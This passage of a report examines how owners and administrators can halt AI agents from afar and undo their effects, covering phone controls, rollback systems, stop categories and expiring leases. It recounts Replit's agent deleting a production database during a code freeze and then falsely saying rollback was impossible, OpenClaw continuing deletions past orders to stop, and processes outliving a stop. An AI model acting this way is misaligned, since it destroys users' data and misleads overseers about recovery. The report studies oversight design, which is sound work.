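Claude Code can notify the user's phone when a long job finishes or when it needs a decision. The settings let the user turn each kind of notification on or off, but not choose other events. Neither kind would reliably alert the user to an agent that is deleting the wrong files by mistake. A user can write "notify me if you delete more than 20 files" into the task, but that warning depends on the same model that is making the mistake. Anthropic warns that Focus modes on the iPhone can delay or suppress notifications, and that battery saving on Android can delay them.

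Users can also fork a session with a command that copies the conversation into a new session, where they can try a different direction. The original session keeps running, so a user who mistakes forking for redirecting the agent could correct the copy while the original continues a deletion. Claude Code prevents this worst case by refusing to fork a busy session.

GitHub offers a similar service for Copilot CLI. Users can watch a session live in GitHub's phone app or on its website, and can stop it at any time, steer it, queue a message or answer permission requests. They can also read and change a plan before Copilot starts on it. For a busy person, reviewing the plan may be more useful than a stop button, since it happens before there is anything to undo.

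GitHub promises to stop the session, but a shell command may keep running afterward, as one did in Joshi's test of a different harness. A Copilot user who stops a session from a phone during a long command should check the command's target, such as a folder or database, before assuming that the work has ended.

OpenClaw's stop command has improved since Yue's accident. But if a shell command keeps running after "/stop", a phone user without SSH can still only ask the agent to kill it, revoke the agent's accounts or find someone at home to turn off the computer.

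### Agents in the cloud

Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer, so turning off a machine at home does not stop the agent. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a dot can continue working after the user closes the app. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, a dot can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps.

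A dot can also start work that nobody asked for. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. Summer Yue knew that OpenClaw was working on her inbox, but a dot's owner may not know that there is a job to stop. The owner therefore needs a list of current work more than someone who gives an agent one task at a time.

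OpenAI says the owner can pause a dot at any time. The pause applies to the whole dot, and on most plans each person has only one, so pausing it to stop a suspicious task presumably also stops unrelated ones, such as a search for a cheaper internet deal. This is acceptable for a few minutes but becomes a nuisance if the owner forgets to resume the dot.

The owner can reach a dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. Texting began on 28 October 2026 as a beta for Pro subscribers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI describes these channels as ways to ask questions, explore ideas and direct the work. Yue was using the same kind of chat channel when OpenClaw treated her orders as conversation. To halt a dot, an owner should use the pause control, or at least try texting "stop" during a harmless job before relying on it.

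Keverenge also reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so people can copy them into a conversation. People other than the owner could then send a dot work. If mail keeps arriving while a dot is paused, the owner should look through it before resuming the dot.

Some of the safeguards on a dot work while the owner is asleep. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that the owner can set and a separate check before a dot acts. In the United States, Plus and Pro subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices on its own that a television the owner bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's policy, but it waits for the owner's approval before starting a refund request, which affects someone else.

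OpenAI gives more cautious advice about ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that browses the web from a hosted computer. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* recommends stopping a task immediately if something seems suspicious and avoiding vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement for the newer product, describes dots as "built to handle everything". A broad assignment makes it harder to decide whether to halt an agent, because few actions fall clearly outside it. If the owner asked only for a list of newsletters, a single deletion would clearly show that something was wrong.

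The same help page recommends enabling only the apps that a task needs and clearing the remote browser's data after a sensitive session. Users take these steps before or after a run, but both make an emergency easier to handle. Connecting fewer apps, for example, leaves the owner with fewer permissions to revoke.

Scheduled tasks need their own control. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT now lists all of a user's active tasks on one page, where the user can pause, edit or delete each one. Before that, a user might have had to remember which chat contained a task. The list also helps a user who notices that something happens every morning but doesn't know which task causes it.

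CMOtech reports that deleting a chat automatically pauses the task attached to it, while deleting a task leaves the chat intact. Pausing the task seems sensible, because someone who deletes a chat probably expects its work to end, and a task that kept running without a visible chat would be hard to trace. A user who was only tidying up can also resume a paused task.

Tasks can run at most once an hour, which limits the damage while the owner is asleep. If a faulty task archives 50 wrong emails per run, it will archive 400 in eight hours. An agent that deletes mail continuously, as OpenClaw did, would reach 400 in a little over two minutes at the three emails a second assumed in earlier examples.

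A Claude Code user can choose between a cloud session and a local one, since Anthropic's phone app opens both. A cloud session doesn't depend on the home computer staying awake, so one fewer connection between the phone and the agent can fail. A local session lets somebody switch the computer off as a last resort, but it gives the agent access to the user's own files.

### What administrators can stop

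In a company, someone else may have to stop an agent because the user who started it is on a flight or has left the firm. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams share in ChatGPT and Slack, give the company some control. According to The Decoder, the company can monitor them through OpenAI's Compliance API, an interface for the customer's own monitoring software, and can pause them if something goes wrong. On the larger plans, administrators decide which groups may create and share agents and which tools they can use. The agents can require approval for sensitive actions such as sending an email.

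Monitoring software could detect a problem at night, when no employee is watching the agent. Somebody still has to decide in advance what it should look for and who may pause an agent that other people depend on.

An administrator who turns off Remote Control for a whole organization may not stop a Claude Code session that is damaging the company's files. If the user started the session in the ordinary way, Anthropic says it keeps running without Remote Control, and the user can no longer stop it from a phone. If the user was running Claude Code as a server that waits for remote connections, the server stops, archives its sessions and exits.

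The change may also be slow to reach an open session, which fetches the organization's policy about once an hour. Turning off Remote Control restricts who may use the feature, so an administrator who wants to halt an agent needs to end its process or revoke its credentials instead.

Administrators can also sign a member out everywhere, which cancels the person's sign-ins and enrolled devices. Anthropic recommends this when someone loses a phone and can't sign in to remove it. It stops a thief from directing the agent, but the owner also has to sign in again before directing it. During an incident, it is therefore better to stop the agent before signing the member out.

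Dots became available in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. Each member can create one, so a firm with 500 employees could have 500 agents that work between conversations. Its administrator needs to be able to find one person's dot quickly, and to pause many at once if a connected app is sending them malicious instructions.

Staufer and colleagues point out that when businesses build their own agents on a platform, the platform's provider can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the model. Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit offer guardrails as optional modules, so a business that doesn't add them may have fewer protections than its managers assume. Before deploying its agent, the business should test the stop control with the real tools connected to test accounts.

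### The comparison with vehicles and machines

Remote Control falls well short of ISO's rule that an emergency stop must always be available. The user has to turn it on in advance, which a factory's emergency stop button doesn't require, and it works only if the company allows it and the process on the computer is still running.

Control of a session moves between devices more safely than it did between the consoles at Nogales. If a user reopens a conversation in a second terminal, Claude Code keeps Remote Control in the first and prints a notice in the second. If another connection takes over a session, the user sees a message saying that this caused the disconnection and to reconnect only if they want the session back.

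The "/resume" command, which switches the terminal to a different conversation, still creates a trap much like the lever at Nogales. A connected phone doesn't receive the new conversation's title or earlier history, but anything the user types on the phone goes to that conversation. Suppose a user switches from sorting photos to cleaning up an archive just before leaving the house. The phone still has the photo job's title, so the user might type "Yes, delete the duplicates", meaning the photos, and the message would go to the agent working on the archive. Sending the new title to the phone would remove most of the danger.

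Claude Code lists background tasks and lets the user stop each one separately, like a machine with a labeled emergency stop for each section. The business platforms that can only stop every agent at once are useful in a general emergency, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a single faulty agent.

Claude Code's permission requests stay open until the user responds. Other dialogs that it forwards to the user's phone close after five minutes by default, and Claude Code then takes the option that involves no action. Missing a question therefore delays the user's work but doesn't cause any files to be lost.

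Agents also leave a record of what led up to a problem, which a remote driver who joins a stuck car has missed. While Remote Control is connected, Claude Code stores the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool activity on Anthropic's servers. The user can scroll back on the phone to the point where the job went wrong.

Claude Code's remote server is easier to restart than a machine after an emergency stop. Running the ordinary start command in the same folder within about four hours of a shutdown brings back every session the server was running, including any that had gone wrong. Someone who shut it down because of one bad session can instead resume a healthy session by its ID.

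If a session crashes while the server is running, a message from the phone makes it available again. Someone who sees alarming output, gets no reply and types "stop" could bring back a session that had already stopped. The model would probably obey, but stopping would now depend on the model's decision.

Machines and agents also differ in who is allowed to stop them. Anyone nearby can press a machine's emergency stop, but Claude Code has an optional beta setting, Trusted Devices, that lets only enrolled phones, browsers and desktop apps view or steer a remote session. The user must also have signed in within the past 18 hours, though a quick face or fingerprint scan can renew an older sign-in. A user who has lost their phone and borrows a friend's must first complete a full sign-in and enroll the device, while the agent keeps working.

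Anthropic's strictness is reasonable because anyone who can use the connection to stop the agent can also use it to give the agent orders. A thief with an unlocked phone could therefore do more harm than the agent would on its own. A control that could only pause the agent would be safe enough to leave with a partner or a colleague.

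## Can the agent's actions be undone after it halts?

Halting an agent prevents further effects but does not undo earlier ones. The Singapore consensus report makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing them. How much that person can reverse depends on what the software saved beforehand and what outside services allow.

### Restoring, compensating and living with it

| Kind of effect | How a person reverses it | Examples | What may remain |
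|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Puts back a saved state | An edited file with an earlier version, a database with backups | The loss of good changes made since the save |
| Compensable | Takes a second action that offsets the first | A refund, a canceled booking | Fees, delays, a record of both actions |
| Irreversible | Cannot reverse it | An email someone has read, leaked customer data | The whole effect |

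*Revisable by Design* (2026) and tianpan.co, an engineering blog, similarly sort agents' actions by whether they can be undone. The same action can fall into different categories depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file is restorable if a backup exists and otherwise irreversible. Summer Yue could restore her emails only while they remained in the trash or the archive.

tianpan.co argues that the developer who connects a tool should classify it, because the model can't know whether an email it has sent can be recalled. But one label per tool may not be enough. A shell command can delete a backed-up file or the only copy, so the harness also has to consider the target. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a class for partly compensable actions and requires explicit authorization for those that nothing can offset.

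### A trip halted midway

A database can group several changes into a transaction and then keep either all of them or none. This rarely works across companies, because an airline won't hold its records open while an agent looks for a hotel. The usual alternative is the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides a long job into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each with a compensating action. If the job fails after three steps, the software runs the compensations in reverse:

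T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

T₁ is the first step and C₁ is the action that offsets it. The offsetting actions run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Suppose an agent is booking a business trip when its owner sees that the dates are wrong and halts it. The prices and terms are hypothetical.

| Step | State at the halt | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
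| 1. Flight, $420 | Booked | Cancel it | A $50 fee |
| 2. Hotel, $600 | Booked | Cancel it, free until 6 PM | Nothing |
| 3. Email telling a client the arrival date | Sent | Send a correction | The client may have made plans |
| 4. Rental car, $180 | Request sent, no reply | Check whether the booking exists, then cancel it | Unknown |
| 5. Restaurant table | Not started | None | Nothing |

The software would deal with the car first, then the email, the hotel and the flight. If the car company never made the booking, the owner would get back $970 of the $1,020 spent.

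The car is the hardest step to undo because the harness stopped waiting before the reply came. If the software assumes the request failed, the owner may pay for a car nobody collects. tianpan.co recommends recording every tool call before sending it, with an identifier the software can later use to check what happened. The record also has to include effects that occur after a cancellation, as they did in Khan's tests.

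A halt can interfere with the repair. Compensations are effects too, so a gate that blocks everything from a canceled run would also block the refund. Revoking the agent's access to the hotel account would stop the software from using that account to cancel the room. One solution is to run the compensations as a separate job with its own credentials, once the owner approves it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation "can itself fail". If the hotel's website is down, the software should keep trying and alert the owner well before 6 PM. It should also abandon the reverse order when a deadline is close. The software can cancel the hotel first because that booking doesn't depend on the car.

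The owner may want to reverse only some of the agent's actions. If the agent booked a flight and a hotel but got only the hotel dates wrong, canceling the flight too would waste $50 on a cancellation fee. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) treats the choice between reversing a whole task and reversing individual tool calls as an open research question. An owner using a phone could make that choice from a list of completed steps that shows the price of undoing each one, such as "Cancel flight: $50 fee".

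### What a coding agent's checkpoints miss

Coding agents mostly rely on saved states. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt, before the agent starts work, and tracks the changes the agent then makes with its file-editing tools. The "/rewind" command lists the user's prompts, and the user can pick one and restore the files, the conversation or both to that point. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

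Checkpointing at each prompt suits someone who sends a prompt every few minutes. If they send one prompt and leave for three hours, the only checkpoint is at the start. Rewinding to undo a mistake from the last ten minutes would also undo the good edits before it.

The table shows which changes rewinding reverses.

| Change | Does rewinding reverse it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit with a file-editing tool | Yes |
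| A change or deletion by a shell command | No |
| A subagent's edit | Usually not |
| An edit by a person or another session | Normally not, unless it is in a file this session also edited |
| An edit to a file that is a symbolic or hard link | No, but a warning gives the number of files skipped |
| A change on an outside service | No |

Shell commands are the most serious gap because agents often use them to delete and move files. If the agent has made no tracked edits since a prompt, the menu doesn't offer to restore the code. A user could conclude that nothing changed, even if the agent deleted a folder with a shell command.

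A partial restore can also leave a project inconsistent. Suppose the agent renames a database column with a shell command and edits the program to use the new name. Rewinding restores the old program but not the old column name, so the program stops working. Restoring the old copy of a file could also remove a correction that a colleague made after the agent edited it.

Anthropic recommends using a version control system such as git to keep a permanent history of a project's files, but git can't restore an outside database or recall an email.

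Rewinding the conversation carries a different risk. The agent loses its record of what it did after the chosen point, so it may email the client a second time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes attacks that exploit such repetition, and others that use a restored state to regain permissions that had ended. The rewind therefore has to preserve a record of irreversible actions.

### Recording how to reverse each action

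An outside service may not let the agent's owner save the service's state, so researchers have built systems that record an inverse for each action. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one. It can have a language model write the inverse or choose from pairs of actions and inverses that a developer has supplied.

A model may write an undo action that doesn't work, so GoEX can test the original action and its undo together in an isolated container. For a database, the model also generates a small stand-in for the real data, so the test could miss a problem. When no undo exists, as with a sent email, GoEX limits what the agent can access. A user might let the agent read email but not send it.

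Undoing an action often requires information that the action destroys. Reversing "Set the price to $12", for example, requires the old price. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places a program between the agent and its database to save this information. Before a command runs, the program copies the rows that the command will change, and afterwards it records which rows the command added. To roll back, it works through its log in reverse, restoring the old rows and deleting the new ones. It blocks any command that it can't make reversible.

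Planarian also saves the files and running processes on the agent's side. Without this, a rollback could restore the database but leave behind a report describing changes that no longer exist. After a rollback, Planarian adds a notice to the agent's context and keeps the earlier conversation, so the model still has a record of what went wrong.

Across 50 database tasks, saving the state after every request and rolling back added 3% to completion time. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests, so the test measured the added time, not how often people recover from real mistakes. The prototype's remote undo works only for databases, and it assumes nobody else is changing the data. If someone corrects one of the agent's wrong prices before the rollback, restoring the old row would erase the correction. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes labeling every write with the task that made it,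 so software can reverse one agent's work without reversing another's.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies undo to agents that repair cloud systems. STRATUS blocks destructive actions it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. After trying a repair of up to 20 commands, it checks whether the cloud system's problems are more severe than before. If they are, it reverses the commands.

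In one example, a successful repair raises the severity score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. Someone who halted this repair halfway would leave the system worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. They would then need to choose between completing the repair and reversing it.

STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of repair problems. Chen and colleagues attribute its success with complex repairs to its ability to undo and retry. The tests used GPT-4o and other models of that period. STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time.

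Few systems can undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that reversing effects on outside systems is even rarer.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent gave Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, false information about what could be restored. SaaStr reports that the agent, which Lemkin was using to build an app, deleted the production (live) database, with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

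The agent then reported that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried it anyway and wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so it is unclear how much of the work Lemkin had to do.

Replit's own documentation, in a passage quoted by The Stack, correctly listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback would reverse. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to this documentation, so its claim to the contrary was probably a guess. Someone who believed it might have begun rebuilding the records by hand, or given up on them. After a halt, the owner should check the service's own settings or manual for recovery options instead of relying on the agent.

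Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and giving the agent access to its documentation. Replit says that rolling back to a checkpoint "never touches your production database", which has its own restore control. Repeating the rollback that worked for Lemkin would now restore the wrong database.

The production control can restore the data to any second in the past seven days by default. After a restore, the owner can go back to a still earlier moment but not forward to a later one, so if the owner knows only that the deletion happened between 2:00 and 2:10, it is safer to try the later times first. It is better still to look at the old data before restoring, which Replit allows without changing anything. Before restoring, the owner should also copy any orders customers have placed since the deletion, because the restore will remove them.

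### Knight Capital

Restoring an earlier state can make matters worse if that state contains the fault. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its server software malfunctioned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

Knight used eight servers to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. On the eighth server, the flag still activated Power Peg instead of the new code.

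Power Peg no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

While the system was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code was still on them, and orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC found that this step "worsened the problem".

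Knight's staff reasonably guessed that removing the latest change would help, because the trouble began just after they installed it. But they restored the old code without restoring the flag's old meaning. An agent's owners could make the same mistake by restoring an old version of a tool while the agent's queued jobs still use the new one.

Knight also tried to repair the system before halting it. The SEC concluded that the firm had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting would have prevented further trades even if nobody understood the cause, but it would not have reversed the completed ones. Knight could at best offset those with opposite trades at the current market price. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

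### Giving a late halt time to work

A person who is away will often halt an agent late, so it helps to postpone the moment when its actions become irreversible. A trash folder does this for deletions, and a delay before sending does it for email. For larger jobs, the agent can work on a copy that replaces the original only at the end.

If an agent sends unwanted emails at a steady rate, the number that a halt comes too late to prevent is

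emails sent = rate × (time until the halt − sending delay)

or zero if the delay is longer than the time until the halt. Suppose an agent writes six wrong emails a minute and its owner halts it after eight minutes. With no delay, 48 emails go out. A ten-second delay saves only one of them, a five-minute delay saves 30, and a ten-minute delay saves them all. The delay should therefore reflect how long an absent owner takes to respond, which may be far longer than the few seconds someone at a keyboard needs to catch a typing error.

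The stop command has to freeze any emails waiting to be sent as well as the agent. Otherwise the outbox will keep sending them after the owner sees "Stopped." Halting the agent also doesn't extend the time left to recover deleted emails if the mail provider empties the trash after 30 days.

*Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that delays all of a task's effects. The system makes local changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the steps together and either releases everything or discards it. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares to post a message based on the summary to a team chat. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could leak the key.

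Cordon caught the problem before release in all 45 risky workflows in the test, while methods modeled on existing defenses caught 14. Discarding local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds. The researchers chose workflows with risks of this kind, so the results don't show how many mistakes Cordon would catch in ordinary use. If its check misses a problem, the owner can still halt the task before release without losing anything outside it.

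Delays have drawbacks. A customer in a support chat won't wait ten minutes for each reply, and an agent that needs an answer to its email can't continue until the email goes out. A thief can also still steal deleted files while they are in the trash. The delay should vary with the action. For a payment that could empty an account, an approval request is safer than a delay, because a delayed payment still goes through if nobody checks it in time.

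### Does easy undo invite carelessness?

People who think they can undo a mistake may take less care to avoid it, but the evidence on this is indirect. Chen and colleagues see bolder action as a benefit, because undo lets STRATUS attempt "ambitious, complex repairs" without the risk of making things permanently worse. GoEX moves the person's check from before an action to after it. Patil and colleagues argue that a result is often easier to judge than the code that produced it, though they accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report. Neither system's results show whether undo makes people less careful.

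Requiring a decision beforehand does not guarantee care either, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

Undo can also be worthwhile even if it makes people less careful. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 actions, all of them permanent. Its owner then adds an undo function that can reverse 90% of mistakes, but supervises less carefully, so the agent makes 20 mistakes in the next 1,000 actions. Only two are permanent. The number of mistakes would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit.

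This calculation assumes that someone notices each reversible mistake in time to undo it, and that the additional mistakes are no more likely than the others to be irreversible. The second assumption fails if people overestimate what undo covers. A Claude Code user who thinks rewinding can restore any deleted folder may approve a shell command that deletes one permanently. An approval request should therefore state whether the person can reverse the action and for how long, as in "Can be undone until 6 PM" or "Cannot be undone".

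## What state should a halt leave behind, and what should happen if contact is lost?

An agent's owner has less to repair if the halt leaves the work in a safe state, one in which people can leave the system alone without causing further harm. Machinery engineers distinguish several ways of reaching such a state, and they require a machine under wireless control to stop by itself if the signal fails. An agent needs something similar, but applying the same rule directly could stop it whenever its owner lost contact, such as on a flight.

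### Three ways to stop

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016) defines three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. The IEC calls this an uncontrolled stop, because the machine may coast before stopping. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

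Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 orders from a shop's old database to a new one in batches of 100. It copies each batch, checks the copies and deletes the originals. It has closed the shop's website so that customers can't place orders during the move. The owner halts the agent when it has moved 62 batches and copied 40 orders from the 63rd.

| Category | Software equivalent | What the halt leaves behind |
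|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kill the agent's processes and block its access to the databases | 40 orders in both databases, and a closed shop |
| 1 | Finish the batch, save the position, reopen the shop, then kill the processes and block access | 6,300 orders in the new database, 3,700 in the old one, and an open shop |
| 2 | Finish the batch, then wait with the processes and access intact | The same split, a closed shop, and an agent that can resume at once |

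Category 0 leaves the most disorder, but it is the right choice if the agent is attaching orders to the wrong customers, because finishing the batch would add 60 more bad copies and delete 100 good originals. If the copies are sound, category 1 is better for an owner who will be away for hours. Category 1 works only if the shop's software can read both databases, so somebody has to prepare the safe state before the migration begins.

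A category 2 stop suits an owner who wants a quick look. Leaving the agent paused for five minutes is harmless, but the shop loses a night's sales if the owner falls asleep. If the owner hasn't responded after 15 minutes, the harness could change the pause to a category 1 stop.

A controlled stop also needs a deadline. If a batch normally takes 5 seconds, the harness might allow 20 and then kill the agent, because a stuck agent will never finish its batch.

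For an emergency stop, the IEC allows only category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. It makes an exception where cutting the power would create additional risks, such as dropping a steel plate held up by an electromagnet. In that case, the machine must monitor whether it stays at rest and cut the power safely if it does not.

The same condition would make sense for an agent's "Pause" button. Khan found effects that happened while a run was supposedly waiting for approval, so a program outside the agent should watch for new effects during a pause and kill the agent if any appear.

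### When stopping does harm

Automated cars show the danger of treating every stop as safe. A car that can't continue safely tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which Kamtam and colleagues describe as a stable and safe stopped state. It typically slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping this way lowers the risk of a collision, but the car can still get in other people's way.

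A collection of 11 incidents, drawn from news reports, hearings and city records, includes cases in which robotaxis stopped where they obstructed traffic. In 2026 a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people. It blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi away. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a San Francisco neighborhood with narrow streets, where they clustered in the traffic lanes and could not move. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

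Some of the other incidents involve cars that failed to stop. One drove away from police during a traffic stop. In another case, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and an automated car then dragged the person. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for the harm, but the car was moving when it dragged the person, so the case is at least as much a warning about what a car does after it stops.

The list can't show how often stopping does harm, because it leaves out the stops that went well. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

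They propose letting people help a car that has stopped. A police officer could direct it with a gesture or a spoken instruction, and a remote operator could advise it when it is uncertain. The car would have to judge whether it had understood the instruction and whether the person had the authority to give it. In one experiment they cite, software recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but this was under controlled conditions. They also describe a company that keeps 70 remote operators available to deal with failures. Remote advice depends on a connection, so the car also needs a fallback for when the connection fails.

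A halted agent can also obstruct people, for example by leaving a shared document locked or, as in the migration, a shop closed. A colleague who finds the document locked is in much the same position as the officer beside the robotaxi, and needs a way to release the lock, preferably one that can't also restart the agent. If one company's control service fails, thousands of agents could stop at once, as the robotaxis did, with too few people available to deal with them.

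### What a machine does when the signal fails

If someone controlling a crane by radio walks out of range, their stop command will not reach it. IEC 62745, a 2017 standard for wireless machine controls, therefore provides for two kinds of stop. In an active stop, the handheld control sends a stop signal. In a passive stop, the machine stops when it receives no valid signal, whether because of distance, interference or a dead battery.

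For this to work, the machine has to be able to tell an idle operator from a broken link. The control can keep sending what the standard calls neutral frames, which command no hazardous movement and only maintain contact. An active stop can be quicker because the machine doesn't have to wait to confirm that the signal is lost. The passive stop covers cases where the control can't send anything.

The manufacturer declares how long the machine waits before stopping. A risk assessment determines this time, and according to IEC 62745 it "should not exceed 0,5 s". In these standards "should" marks a recommendation, so half a second is not an absolute limit. The IEC's general standard for machines gives no figure and leaves the time to the risk assessment.

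The machine must not restart just because the signal returns. Otherwise, if an operator was pushing a lever forward when contact failed, the machine could lurch forward when contact resumed. IEC 62745 requires the machine to ignore hazardous commands until it has received a neutral frame. The operator must then act deliberately, for example by releasing the lever and pushing it again.

Several of the IEC's other rules for wireless controls would suit a phone app that controls an agent:

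- The control warns the operator before a weak signal or low battery breaks the link.
- The emergency stop on a portable control is never the only one.
- While a machine is running, control can pass from one portable control to another only if both are set to the same mode. This resembles the interlock proposed after the Nogales crash.

A moving vehicle can't always stop safely where it is. Kamtam and colleagues cite guidance from the British Standards Institution that an automated vehicle should be able to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre when its connection is compromised or lost. The vehicle therefore needs enough autonomy to reach a safe place without its remote driver. The fallback also has to suit the fault that triggers it. The Predator's lost-link procedure didn't, because it required an aircraft with no engine power to climb.

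### Permissions that expire

Half a second would be far too short for most agents. A crane operator is supposed to watch the crane, but an agent's owner has left on purpose, with a phone that may disconnect whenever it is locked. The harness should therefore monitor whether a stop command could reach it, not whether the owner is online. It can do this by regularly contacting a control service that holds any stop commands from the owner or a colleague. The IEC's rule likewise concerns whether the control can operate the machine, not whether the operator is paying attention.

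One way to handle lost contact is for the control service to send a regular heartbeat and the harness to stop the agent if several fail to arrive. Another is a lease, which is a permission that expires. A gate like Khan's lets effects through until a set time, and the control service keeps extending that time. The lease is safer if the harness freezes, because it expires without a program having to detect missed heartbeats and stop the agent.

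The gate has to check the time immediately before it releases each effect. Otherwise, a laptop could go to sleep after the check and send the email when it wakes hours later. A lease also shares a weakness with the access tokens described earlier, since the agent can keep acting until the lease expires.

The length of the lease involves a tradeoff. A long one allows a large overrun when contact fails, and a short one stops the agent for trivial network faults. If the agent works at a steady rate and contact doesn't return before the lease expires, the overrun is

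effects after contact fails = rate × (length of lease − time since last renewal)

Suppose an agent on a cloud computer is deleting three emails a second. It loses contact with the control service just as its owner presses stop, but it can still reach the mail provider. The harness tries to renew the lease halfway through and, if that fails, keeps trying. In an average month, the link to the control service has 60 outages of 20 seconds, eight of three minutes and one of two hours. These figures are hypothetical.

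| Length of lease | Average overrun | Largest overrun | Unnecessary stops a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 23 emails | 30 emails | 69 |
| 1 minute | 135 emails | 180 emails | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 1,350 emails | 1,800 emails | 1 |
| 1 hour | 8,100 emails | 10,800 emails | 1 |

The last column assumes that the agent runs all month and does nothing wrong. Lengthening the lease from ten seconds to a minute prevents 60 unnecessary stops and adds at most 150 emails to the overrun. Lengthening it from ten minutes to an hour adds up to 9,000 emails and prevents no stops, because the two-hour outage outlasts both leases. A sensible lease is therefore a little longer than common outages.

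The choice between one minute and ten depends on how much time an unnecessary stop wastes. If the job waits half an hour for the owner each time, nine stops a month waste four and a half hours, compared with half an hour for one stop. The agent would lose much less time if it could resume by itself when contact returned. Machinery standards forbid this kind of restart because a person may have stepped into the machine's path while it was stopped.

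When an agent reconnects, the main danger is that it missed a stop command the owner sent during the outage. The harness should collect any waiting stop commands before it renews the lease, much as a machine must receive a neutral frame before it obeys other commands. If it finds none, it could resume reversible work and ask the owner about the rest.

A lease can also limit the number of effects. Suppose it lasts an hour or 200 deletions, whichever comes first. An agent that deletes one email a minute could work through most outages, but one that deletes three a second would have to stop after about 67 seconds without contact. The overrun could not exceed 200 emails in either case. The fast agent would need to renew its lease more often, and a three-minute outage would stop it.

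### Should an agent continue while its owner is offline?

A stricter design would require the owner to renew the lease personally. With a 30-minute lease, an agent whose owner was on an eight-hour flight without internet access would work for half an hour and then wait, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. An owner asleep at home would have to wake every 30 minutes to tap "Continue" and might soon tap it without looking, just as most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

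Stopping can also do more harm than continuing. If an agent stops halfway through a payroll, some employees don't get paid. But an agent that starts deleting the wrong mail at three emails a second could delete 86,400 during the flight. A single rule for the whole job would leave one of these risks in place.

The harness can instead decide according to the next action and how easily someone could reverse it. The limits in the table are examples.

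| Next action | Owner offline, control service reachable | Control service unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or write a draft | Continue | Continue |
| Move an email to the trash | Continue, up to a total the owner set | Continue for ten minutes or 200 emails, then pause |
| Book a hotel with free cancellation | Continue, within a spending limit | Wait |
| Send an email or make a payment | Wait, unless the owner approved it in advance | Wait |
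| Finish a small step that would be harmful to leave half done | Finish it, then apply the rules above | Finish it, then pause |

The last row follows an IEC note that a machine may need to reach a predetermined state before it stops. A developer should define these steps in advance, because otherwise an agent could treat the entire job as one step it has to finish.

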